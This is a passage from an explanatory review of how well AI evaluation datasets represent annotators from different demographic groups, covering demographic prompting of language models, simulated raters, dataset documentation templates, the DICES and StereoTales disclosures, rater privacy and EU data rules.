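| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |

The models partly reproduced the racial differences in offensiveness ratings, correctly raising their ratings when told to answer as a Black person and lowering them when told to answer as a White person. Their politeness ratings put the three racial groups in the wrong order. The models also raised their offensiveness ratings when told to answer as a woman, although women's ratings were almost identical to the overall average.

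Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the Black profile exaggerated the real difference by about half (0.080 compared with 0.052). The human figure of 0.052 is too uncertain to support a precise ratio. Under the earlier assumptions, an average from 32 raters has a 95% interval of about ±0.05 on this scale, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.10.

Exaggeration also can't fully explain why the scores got worse. A model that started at the overall average would be 0.052 below Black raters, and a rise of 0.080 would bring it closer, to 0.028 above them. Yet the models' scores fell by 0.074, nearly the largest fall that a general rise of 0.080 can cause. The most likely explanation is that the models already rated most of these comments at least as offensive as Black raters did, so any rise took them further away.

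The rest of the results fit this explanation. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more the model's score fell (correlation −0.93). On politeness, the models started too low, at 0.38 compared with 0.58 for the human raters, so raising their ratings improved the scores (correlation 0.75). Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction of the group's actual difference. A positive Δs can therefore mean that a profile happened to correct a general error. Scoring each profile against a group it does not describe would also help. If a Black profile moves a model closer to White raters just as much as it does to Black raters, it has added nothing specific to Black raters.

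The wording of the profile also matters. In a second version, the model read a short interview in which it had already described itself, for example as White. This lowered Δs by a further 0.020 on average among instruction-tuned models and made it negative for all sixteen groups, including White raters and men. For Black raters, Δs fell by only 0.008, from −0.027 to −0.035. The harm to Black raters is thus fairly robust to wording, unlike the gains for White raters and men.

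Occhipinti and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in these effects by resampling both models and raters. For Black raters overall, the 95% interval for Δs was −0.048 to −0.020. However, many comments have only one Black rater. For these comments, resampling can only draw the same person's rating again, so the method treats that rating as certain, and the true interval is probably wider.

### Other tests of demographic prompting

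Sun and colleagues asked nine models how someone from a particular group would rate a text, such as how offensive a White person thinks it is. The table shows how many models moved significantly closer to that group's ratings, or significantly further from them, compared with a prompt that named no group.

| | Closer | Further away | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, White raters | 8 | 0 | 1 |
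| Offensiveness, Black raters | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Offensiveness, Asian raters | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Politeness, White raters | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Politeness, Black raters | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | 2 | 4 | 3 |

On offensiveness, naming the group in the prompt helped models match White raters more reliably than other groups. Occhipinti and colleagues found much the same with different models and a different prompt. But on politeness, naming the group did not help any model match White raters, so the advantage for the majority does not hold for every kind of judgement.

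Some of these models often failed to give a usable answer. With no group named, GPT-3.5 gave an invalid response on 1.3% of the offensive comments. That rate rose to 23% when it was asked about a White person, 45% for an Asian person and 71% for a Black person. Its apparent improvement for Black raters was therefore measured on fewer than a third of the comments, probably the milder ones. GPT-4 always answered, but its predictions for Black raters did not improve on offensiveness and got worse on politeness.

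Any extra text in a prompt can change a model's answers, so Schäfer and colleagues also gave their two models irrelevant facts about the annotator, such as a house number, a star sign and a favourite colour. These sometimes changed the ratings more than the demographic profiles did, especially on offensiveness. The team still concluded that demographic profiles have more systematic effects, because their effects varied between groups while those of the irrelevant facts did not. But they did not test whether either kind of prompt brought the models' ratings closer to those of the people described.

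Longer profiles do not seem to help, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that adding attributes can reduce agreement with human raters. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) tries a more careful prompt. The model gives a baseline rating, reasons about how the annotator's group might read the post, and then predicts a shift from the baseline. Under the instructions, the right shift is zero whenever the group reads the post about the same as everyone else. This directly addresses the error in the women's profile, though a model must still identify when the groups agree.

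### Groups with one rater

Occhipinti and colleagues have scores for only three racial groups: Asian, Black and White. The other categories they dropped include two age brackets with only one rater each.

Schäfer and colleagues kept more of the rare groups in their data. Their sample contained roughly a third of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, including 97 from Native American raters and 17 from Arab American raters. Each person rated about 50 comments, and about a third of those ratings were sampled, so these figures correspond to five or six Native American people and one Arab American. Among the racial groups, GPT-4o changed its ratings most when told to answer as an Arab American, by 0.32 points on average, compared with 0.18 for White profiles. One person's ratings cannot show whether that change was an improvement. Schäfer and colleagues marked these figures as unreliable and combined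 the rarest groups as "other race" in their regression.

Training a model on the ratings does not solve the problem. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic attributes helped their fine-tuned model mainly with raters who had a unique combination of attributes.

Adding attributes to a rater's anonymous identifier was no better than using the identifier alone. The model had apparently learned to use rare profiles to identify individual raters.

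The intimacy ratings include only one Pacific Islander, a man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education or less. A model trained on his ratings can learn to associate the words "Pacific Islander" with his habits. It may then predict his ratings of new tweets well and appear to have learned how Pacific Islanders judge intimacy. Testing the model on new raters cannot show whether it has, because that would require at least two Pacific Islanders, one in the training data and another in the test data.

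If a group has only two raters, a researcher could train a model on one person's ratings and test it on the other's, but the result would depend on whether those two people happened to rate alike. Unless a group has many raters, a high score for it may only mean that the model has learned one person's rating habits.

Another possible explanation, which Orlikowski and colleagues mention, is that people with rare profiles may have had unusual experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. In that case, the attributes would carry real information. More raters with the same profile would be needed to tell whether this is happening or the model is simply recognising individual raters. They also cite Fleisig and colleagues, who earlier found that demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings and identifiers did not, so the result may depend on the dataset or the type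 of model.

Models trained with identifiers also better reproduced the spread of ratings on comments that divided people. Past ratings from many individuals may therefore be a better basis for modelling disagreement than demographic labels, but there are no past ratings from groups missing from the annotator pool.

### Can simulated raters fill the gap?

Some researchers and companies have proposed using language models in place of people who are hard to recruit. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, including three commercial products. The stated benefits included speed or scale (14 proposals), lower cost (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting people from harm (six). The last is a fair point when people would otherwise have to rate abusive comments.

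Agnew and colleagues distinguish practical objections from objections of principle. They accept that better models might overcome the practical ones, which include made-up answers, attitudes frozen at the time of training, and poor coverage of minority opinions.

Their objections of principle would remain even if a simulation were accurate. Replacing people with simulated raters shifts power to the developer, because human raters can withdraw, object to the questions or tell a journalist that a project is mistreating people. This shift matters most for groups that technology projects have already excluded or exploited. It also bears on the Indigenous data principles described earlier, because a simulated Māori panel would produce a score in the community's name without giving the community any say.

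If the only aim is to estimate a group's average rating, accuracy matters more than whether the group's members took part. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested accuracy with 3,200 people, 16 demographic identities and four models from 2023. The researchers collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating that group, then measured which set of answers the models' answers resembled more.

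When asked what life is like for members of a group, the models often gave answers that resembled those of outsiders, particularly for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 was prompted to give its views on immigration as someone with impaired vision, its answer began with not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training text, in which explicit mentions of a group often come from people outside it.

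They found no such effect on annotation tasks, which included judging whether three messages were toxic. They therefore consider simulated raters acceptable for some uses, such as labelling a dataset that would otherwise be too expensive. But this result offers limited reassurance, because stating an identity made little difference to anyone's answers on these tasks. If members and outsiders answer almost alike, a model can't noticeably resemble one more than the other.

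The models also gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings. When the randomness of GPT-4's output was increased, it began producing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. A simulated panel would therefore tend to hide disagreement within a group, even where the panel's average rating was right.

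Wang and colleagues expected newer models to have the same faults if developers kept training them to predict web text, but made no claim about other kinds of training. Occhipinti and colleagues' results complicate this account, because profiles improved the base models, which are the closest to pure text prediction, and losses for minority groups appeared only after instruction tuning.

The study itself included no Hispanic or Indigenous participants, partly because the team could test only groups it could recruit in sufficient numbers on Prolific. When a group's members are hard to recruit as raters, it is equally hard to recruit them to test whether a model can replace them.

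### The case that models can beat human raters

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) defend simulation on statistical grounds. They treat a group's overall judgement as a quantity to estimate, and describe conditions in which language models estimate it better than human annotators do, including annotators from the group itself. They report that these conditions are common in practice, but also identify limits beyond which human judgement remains essential.

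One person's rating is a poor guide to a group's average, which makes this result less surprising. Under the assumptions used earlier for POPQUORN, a single rating typically differs from the group's average for that comment by about 1.03 points. A model with a typical error of 0.5 points would be as accurate as the average of about four raters, and POPQUORN has only about one rating from a Black annotator per comment.

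Being more accurate than one rater is also a weak test. Sun and colleagues report that the comments' average offensiveness ratings have a standard deviation of 0.76 points around an overall mean of 1.88. A program that rated every comment 1.88 would therefore typically be off by about 0.76 points, less than one person's 1.03. A useful simulation has to be more accurate than that program, and if it is claimed to represent a particular group, it also has to be more accurate than a model given no profile. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) includes the first comparison, testing four models against both random guesses and the dataset's average rating before combining model-generated ratings with human ones.

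The advantage also shrinks when the aim is to estimate a group's average across many comments. Much of the error in human ratings cancels out as more people take part, but if a model consistently rates half a point too high for a group, averaging over more comments doesn't remove the error. Mehrotra and colleagues found errors of this kind in GPT-5.2. When the prompt included profiles, its estimates of three age groups' offensiveness ratings were off by more than 19 percentage points on average. For people aged 50 and over, the error was 28 points, and correcting the model with a small set of human ratings reduced it to between 5 and 6. For people aged 35 to 49, none of the 20 intervals based on profiles alone contained the correct value.

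Amin and colleagues' argument is therefore most useful for a group with a moderate number of raters. Researchers can measure the model's error on the ratings they have, then use the model for comments that few members of the group have rated. If a group has no raters, researchers cannot tell whether the model is accurate for that group. Its accuracy for White or Black Americans is weak evidence of its accuracy for Navajo or Samoan people, because the effect of a profile varied so much even among the groups that researchers could check.

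### Newer models

These tests lag well behind the models people now use. GPT-5.2 is the newest model that any of these teams compared with ratings by demographic group, and its published coverage on offensiveness is broken down by age. Wang and colleagues used models from 2023, Schäfer and colleagues used two from 2024, and the largest model in Occhipinti and colleagues' study has 70 billion parameters.

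If the pattern in that study continued, newer models would match every group better and still respond badly to profiles. This is a guess, because the strongest current models differ from the tested models in both training and size, and many of them reason before answering. Testing them on the existing ratings would be cheap, since GPT-4o cost Schäfer and colleagues $54. But POPQUORN has been public since 2023, so a newer model may have seen the ratings during training, and a better score could partly reflect memorization. Collecting ratings from new people would avoid both that problem and the repeated use of the same 32 Black raters.

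### One country's panel for ten languages

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, but all of its human judgements came from a single national panel. The team had 23 models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, write short stories in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the model generated the rest. From about 650,000 stories, the team extracted 1,580 links between attributes, each appearing at least twice as often as expected. For example, twelve of the models linked Jewish characters with jobs in finance.

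To decide which links were harmful stereotypes, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific. Each rated 50 links on a five-point scale, which gave about eight ratings per link. A link counted as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more. By this standard, each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful links.

The panel was 89.9% White, so only about 25 people came from all other groups combined. On average, they supplied fewer than one of the eight ratings for each link, and one rating can seldom change the median of the eight. If British Asian raters saw a harm that others missed in a link about South Asian characters, the published label would rarely reflect it.

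Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately used only British raters. They argue that a global panel would have produced polarised ratings, and that a uniform panel provides a consistent reference point. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it is a poor basis for deciding what is harmful in each language, because the links the models made varied a great deal between languages. Roughly half of the harmful links that a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the team associates with developing countries, where British raters have the least experience of its effects.

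The paper describes its counts of harmful links as conservative lower bounds, because British raters may miss harms that local people would recognise. The counts could also be too high, since British raters may object to links that most people in Egypt or India consider harmless and that a local panel would leave out.

The same uncertainty affects their comparison of human and model judgements. The 23 models also rated the links, and their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the panel's. Compared with the panel, the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, income and immigration status, and slightly overrated it for gender. Le Jeune and colleagues call the underrating a blind spot shared by models from different countries, but acknowledge that the list of attributes probably depends on the panel. Ratings from Indian or Brazilian people might produce a different list.

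This gap is easier to repair than most, because the links do not depend on who rated them. The team has released its data and the code for its rating website, so another group could recruit people to re-rate the same 1,580 links. At 50 links per person and eight ratings per link, each new country would need about 250 people. Comparing groups within a country would take more people, and a new panel would not add the languages missing from the stories. Native speakers had to translate every prompt by hand, and the ten languages include no Indigenous language and none from sub-Saharan Africa.

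## How dataset makers disclose who the annotators were

Readers can see that the StereoTales panel was too White to represent British minorities only because Le Jeune and colleagues published its makeup. Many dataset makers publish much less. Several templates can help them describe their annotators, but a maker can complete any of the main ones without mentioning a group that had no annotators.

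### What the templates ask about annotators

The best-known template is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. It is a list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected it and how others should use it. One question covers who took part in the data collection and what they earned. Another covers subpopulations, such as age groups, but only among the people the data describes. A maker can therefore complete a datasheet without giving the age, race or country of any annotator.

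Data statements go further, and the version by McMillan-Major and Bender has a separate section on annotators. It covers their number, age, gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status, first language, skill in the dataset's language and relevant training. It also covers the people who wrote the annotation guidelines, who can influence every label. Under its guide, makers should list the actual categories instead of writing "all races", and should state whether annotators described themselves or someone else estimated their background. They must also say when information is missing.

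That last rule applies to things the makers don't know, such as annotators' race when nobody asked, but it does not clearly apply to groups they know are absent. The guide tells makers to describe the annotator groups "represented in the dataset", so listing the four groups that had raters would be enough. Makers could name the missing groups in the separate section on limitations, but the guide does not specifically require it. The guide also suggests comparing the annotators with the people who produced the language in the dataset. For a set of tweets in African American English, that comparison would show if the pool had no Black raters.

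*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a template specifically for documenting crowdsourced annotation. Its questions range from the wording of the task to the dataset's upkeep after release, and six concern the choice of annotators. One reads: "If you have any aggregated sociodemographic statistics about your annotator pool, please describe." Dataset makers can skip this question if they have no such statistics. Otherwise, they can give overall percentages without reporting how many ratings each item received from each group.

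Another question addresses absent groups more directly. Makers should consider which communities a model trained on the data might affect, then answer: "Are these communities represented in your annotator pool?" A useful answer would name the communities and give the number of raters from each.

Díaz and colleagues provide a worked example in which an imaginary team collects toxicity ratings of 20,000 English-language tweets from people who have experienced online harassment. The team sets targets for gender and age but not for race, because its annotators live in several regions. It answers a question about communities by saying it selected people who are vulnerable to toxic language. Elsewhere it reports "decent representation among marginalized groups" and refers readers to the released dataset for details. A dataset maker who copied this answer would leave readers unable to tell whether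 any annotators were Indigenous.

### A field that software can read

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar et al., 2024) presents Croissant-RAI, a set of fields that makers can attach to a dataset so that search engines and machine-learning software can find its documentation. The fields include annotator demographics and the number of human labels per item. Some other templates produce documents for people to read.

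Both fields hold free text, so an entry as vague as "diverse crowdworkers" would be valid. Software can find and display the description of the annotators, but it can't reliably search for, for example, datasets with at least 30 Native American raters. The field for labels per item also takes only one entry, which suits a total better than a separate figure for each group.

Jain and colleagues' example entry, for DICES-350, gives the number of raters of each gender, generation and racial group. This is more than most makers disclose, but the entry lists only groups that had raters. It describes the 104 people who remained after quality checks, while the public file contains all 123, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Anyone who relies on the entry and loads the file without filtering it will also get the rejected raters' work, as Orlikowski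 and colleagues seem to have done.

Another of the paper's examples shows how easily errors get into free text. The entry for biases in ROOTS, a huge collection of text for training language models, mentions ratings of hate speech and misinformation "for each conversation", but ROOTS is not a collection of rated conversations. The wording closely matches a sentence in the DICES paper, so someone probably pasted it into the wrong entry. Software that checks only whether a field contains text would miss the error.

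A structured field would work better. It could have one row for each option on the demographic form, showing how many people chose it, how many of them were kept after quality checks and the average number of ratings per item. Makers would have to fill in every row, so absent groups would appear as zeros.

### How often makers report it

Vidgen and Derczynski's 2020 review found detailed annotator information for only 12 of 63 datasets. Disclosure may have improved since then, because the review predates CrowdWorkSheets and Croissant-RAI.

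*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) is a newer and much larger audit of documentation in general, covering 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, where makers would discuss biases and limitations, received the smallest share of the text. These results do not replace the earlier figure of 12 in 63, because a maker can fill in every section without describing the annotators.

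Some makers have nothing to report because they never planned for a varied pool. In *A Hunt for the Snark*, Kapania and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 44 to learn why. The practitioners often had thoughtful views about what diversity among annotators could mean, but rarely designed their data collection around it. They knew little about how annotators were hired and struggled to work out how diversity should affect annotation. Kapania and colleagues link this inaction to a widespread belief that data work should be neutral and objective.

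The hiring problem is the easiest to fix, because a client can ask a vendor to pass on an anonymous survey. The DICES raters filled in one under ID numbers the vendors had assigned. Deciding which characteristics matter is harder. A template can't specify them because they depend on the task, as the differences between POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings showed.

For some tasks, it is reasonable to believe that annotators' backgrounds don't affect the data. Segment Anything, an image dataset that Meta released in 2023, is an example. According to its documentation, 130 annotators, all based in Kenya, outlined objects in photographs, and the makers did not think the annotators' backgrounds had a meaningful effect on the data. This disclosure is probably enough for object outlines, but for ratings of offensiveness it would leave out most of what a user needs, since Kenya has dozens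 of ethnic groups and its people differ in age, religion and first language.

### Two disclosures from 2026

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models understand emotions. People recruited through Prolific described 1,000 emotional events from their own lives. For each of 500 of these accounts, five other people judged how the writer felt. The paper states that all participants were English speakers in the United States or the United Kingdom, and that the results may not hold for other languages and cultures.

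This is a clear statement about absent countries, but it does not cover absent groups within the two countries. For participants' demographics, the team relied on information that Prolific already held. This saved participants from answering the same questions again, but it also limited the researchers to the platform's categories. They used the same information to write profiles for the models, so a group that Prolific does not record could not appear in a profile either.

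*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail about a much smaller pool. Nine annotators labelled 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. They marked whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. A team of three nationals from each country labelled all 3,200 of its comments. The paper reports gender, age bands, fields of study, languages and pay for each team, but not for individuals, because people could easily recognise someone in a group of three.

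These details let readers check points the paper does not discuss at length. Each annotator worked for 10 to 12 hours, spending about 11 to 14 seconds per comment. Daily pay ranged from about $4.40 in India to nearly $14 in Kenya. The annotators' languages are the most useful detail, because readers can compare them with the paper's estimate of which languages appear in the comments.

| Country | Languages the annotators reported | Languages in the comments that nobody listed | Agreement on whether a comment refers to gender (alpha) |
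|---|---|---|---|
| India | English, Hindi, Bengali, partial familiarity with others | Tamil (11% of comments), Telugu (3%), Marathi (2%) | 0.80 |
| Kenya | English, Swahili, Sheng, Kikuyu, Kamba, Luo | Somali (5%) | 0.79 |
| Nigeria | English, Hausa, Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin (18%), Igbo (7%) | 0.54 |

The Nigerian annotators may well have understood Pidgin without listing it, but the Igbo gap is more likely to be real. About 220 of the Nigerian comments contain Igbo, and Koch and colleagues list an Igbo phrase meaning "good woman" among the expressions annotators disagreed on. Some read such phrases as plain description and others as praise or a stereotype.

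The language gaps don't fully explain the differences in agreement, since the Indian team agreed most despite the Tamil comments. Annotators could use a translation tool, and three people who read the same translation may agree even if the translation is wrong. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the teams did not cover every language, and that annotators recruited through professional networks cannot represent their countries.

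The researchers were not entirely consistent in protecting the annotators' privacy. One table omits sensitive characteristics because the teams are small, according to its caption, but the text of the same appendix gives several of them. It reports that each team has only one man and that the Nigerian team has only one person in their forties. When one Kenyan annotator did not complete the optional questionnaire, the researchers filled in that person's characteristics from their own knowledge and included them in the published team totals, so making the questionnaire optional gave that annotator little protection.

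### A disclosure table for DICES-350

DICES-350 is better documented than most rating datasets, so it shows what is still missing when makers disclose a lot. Aroyo and colleagues published the demographic form and the results. The form offered eight named racial or ethnic groups and let people tick more than one, while the paper reports five. The table matches the form's groups to the paper's by name.

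| Option on the form | Recruited | Kept, and so ratings per conversation | Group in the analysis | Claims the published counts support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 25 | White | Group results |
| Black or African American | 29 | 23 | Black | Group results |
| Latino, Hispanic or Spanish origin | 22 | 22 | Latine | Group results |
| East or South-East Asian | 26, with the row below | 21, with the row below | Asian | Combined results only |
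| Indian subcontinent | See above | See above | Asian | Combined results only |
| Middle Eastern or North African | Not reported | Not reported | None | None |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Not reported | Not reported | None | None |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | Not reported | Not reported | None | None |
| More than one option | 16 | 13 | Multiracial | Results for a very mixed group |
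| Other, or prefer not to answer | Not reported | Not reported | None | None |

The five published groups account for all 123 people, so either nobody chose an unreported option or the researchers placed those who did in one of the five groups. The table does not show which, so a researcher who wants to study Native American raters cannot tell whether the file contains some under another label.

The last question on the form was whether the person belonged to any minority group that the survey had not covered. People could answer yes, no or "prefer not to answer", but had no space to name the group. TensorFlow's list of fields for the released files does not include the answers.

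In their limitations, Aroyo and colleagues encourage others to use finer categories, but they do not name the groups for which the dataset has no results. They could have fixed this in two sentences by stating that the dataset supports no conclusions about Middle Eastern, Native American or Pacific Islander raters and giving the number of people who ticked each of those options.

### Ten Indigenous raters under another label

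A second paper, by Homan and colleagues, shows that some Indigenous people did take part. They analysed the raters kept from DICES-350 and DICES-990 together, using different racial categories, and counted ten Indigenous raters. Their Indigenous category includes American Indians, Alaska Natives, Indigenous Mexicans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Ten is two more than PRISM has, but the published count combines both datasets and doesn't show how many of the ten rated DICES-350.

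The two papers label many of the same people differently. Aroyo and colleagues list 66 multiracial raters in DICES-990 alone. Homan and colleagues count only 11 across both datasets, along with 46 South Asian raters and 44 who did not report their race. Most of the people whom the first paper calls multiracial must therefore have a different label, or none, in the second. This supports the earlier suspicion that "multiracial" in DICES-990 was a catch-all for people who did not fit the other four groups. (The second paper's counts have a smaller problem of their own: its racial categories add up to 256 people, although it reports 252 raters.)

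Homan and colleagues reported that Indigenous raters responded particularly strongly to how harmful a conversation was, and that education affected their ratings differently from those of other groups. The second finding is especially fragile. About a fifth of all the raters had no education beyond high school, and if the same was true of the Indigenous raters, the comparison by education compares two people with eight.

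The paper gives the number of raters, ten, so readers can see how little evidence there is. The number would be more useful if it also appeared in the abstract, which mentions both findings without it. Anyone who reads only the abstract could take the findings for established facts about Indigenous people.

### Disclosure and the risk of identifying raters

Evaluating AI against the judgements of different demographic groups requires linking ratings to raters' groups, and those links can expose the raters. According to TensorFlow's list of fields, each row of the released DICES files gives a rater's ID number, gender, age group, education and racial group. It also includes the rater's original answer about race, which the researchers simplified to five categories.

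With two genders, three age groups, two levels of education and five racial groups, a rater can have any of 60 profiles. If the 104 raters in DICES-350 were spread evenly at random across them, the chance that a given rater shared a profile with nobody else would be

(1 − 1/60)^103 ≈ 0.18

About 18 raters would then have a unique profile, and the original answers about race would raise that number. A colleague who knew that someone had worked on the project could identify that person from a rare profile, much as the model trained by Orlikowski and colleagues did.

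To identify someone from a unique profile, an outsider would also have to know that the person took part. The outsider would then have that person's opinions on 350 conversations. About 22% of these concern race and 14% politics, so the ratings could embarrass the person in front of an employer or family.

The release may also undo the merger that Homan and colleagues used to protect four Middle Eastern or North African raters. If the public file contains their complete original answers, anyone can separate those four people again. Researchers can also use the original answers to recover groups that the published categories hide, so removing the answers would protect a few raters but make some coverage gaps permanent.

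It is also unclear what the raters agreed to. The form said that their answers would be linked to their ratings by a number, not a name, and might be part of a public data release. It also said, in the same sentence, that their answers would be shared only "in the aggregate". A rater could easily have taken that to rule out a file with one row for each person's rating of each conversation. The makers asked about sexual orientation, transgender status and disability but did not include them in the released fields.

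Publishing group counts carries much less privacy risk than publishing linked ratings. Reporting a zero carries almost none, because the group has no members to identify, so privacy is a poor reason to leave absent groups out of a disclosure. Very small groups need more care. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend ranges, but a range of "0 to 4" would hide whether a group was absent or had a few members. A range of "1 to 4" would protect the members while still showing that the group was present.

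A range can also fail to hide a group's size if readers can calculate it from the other numbers. If a pool has 104 people and the counts published for the other groups add up to 101, the remaining group must have three members. A dataset maker can prevent this by giving ranges for at least two groups.

The ratings themselves may need stronger protection. Dataset makers can release them only to researchers who sign an agreement, or keep them private and calculate scores on request, as a community-run evaluation might. Publishing group averages can still reveal individual ratings, because when a group has only one rater for an item, as is often true of Asian raters in POPQUORN, the average is that person's rating.

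### European rules on ethnic data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats racial and ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. Dataset makers can ask annotators about their ethnicity, but they need a legal basis and a plan for protecting the answers. The regulation still covers data in which numbers replace names if someone could reasonably work out who the people are, but it would normally not cover a count of annotators in a large group.

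A lack of population figures can be a bigger obstacle than the law. France's census has no question about race or ethnicity, so a dataset maker there cannot recruit a pool that matches the census on either.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and testing data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also manage how they label the data and look for gaps in it. Many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing count as high-risk. The article would probably cover a hiring tool that scored the politeness of applicants' emails, but not an ordinary chatbot that helps people write them.

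The Act does not explicitly require representative annotators. It refers to the people on whom a provider intends the system to be used, which for the hiring tool means the applicants. A provider could argue that emails from a wide range of applicants are enough. The counterargument is that a politeness score consists of annotators' judgements, so a pool drawn from one group could build that group's norms into the tool however varied the emails are. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the text also allows the first.

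Article 10 also allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data, including ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. This could help a company check whether its tool's scores match the judgements of different ethnic groups.

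As passed in 2024, the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 10 places its duties on providers of high-risk systems, so a research team that only publishes a benchmark has no duty under it to say who the annotators were.
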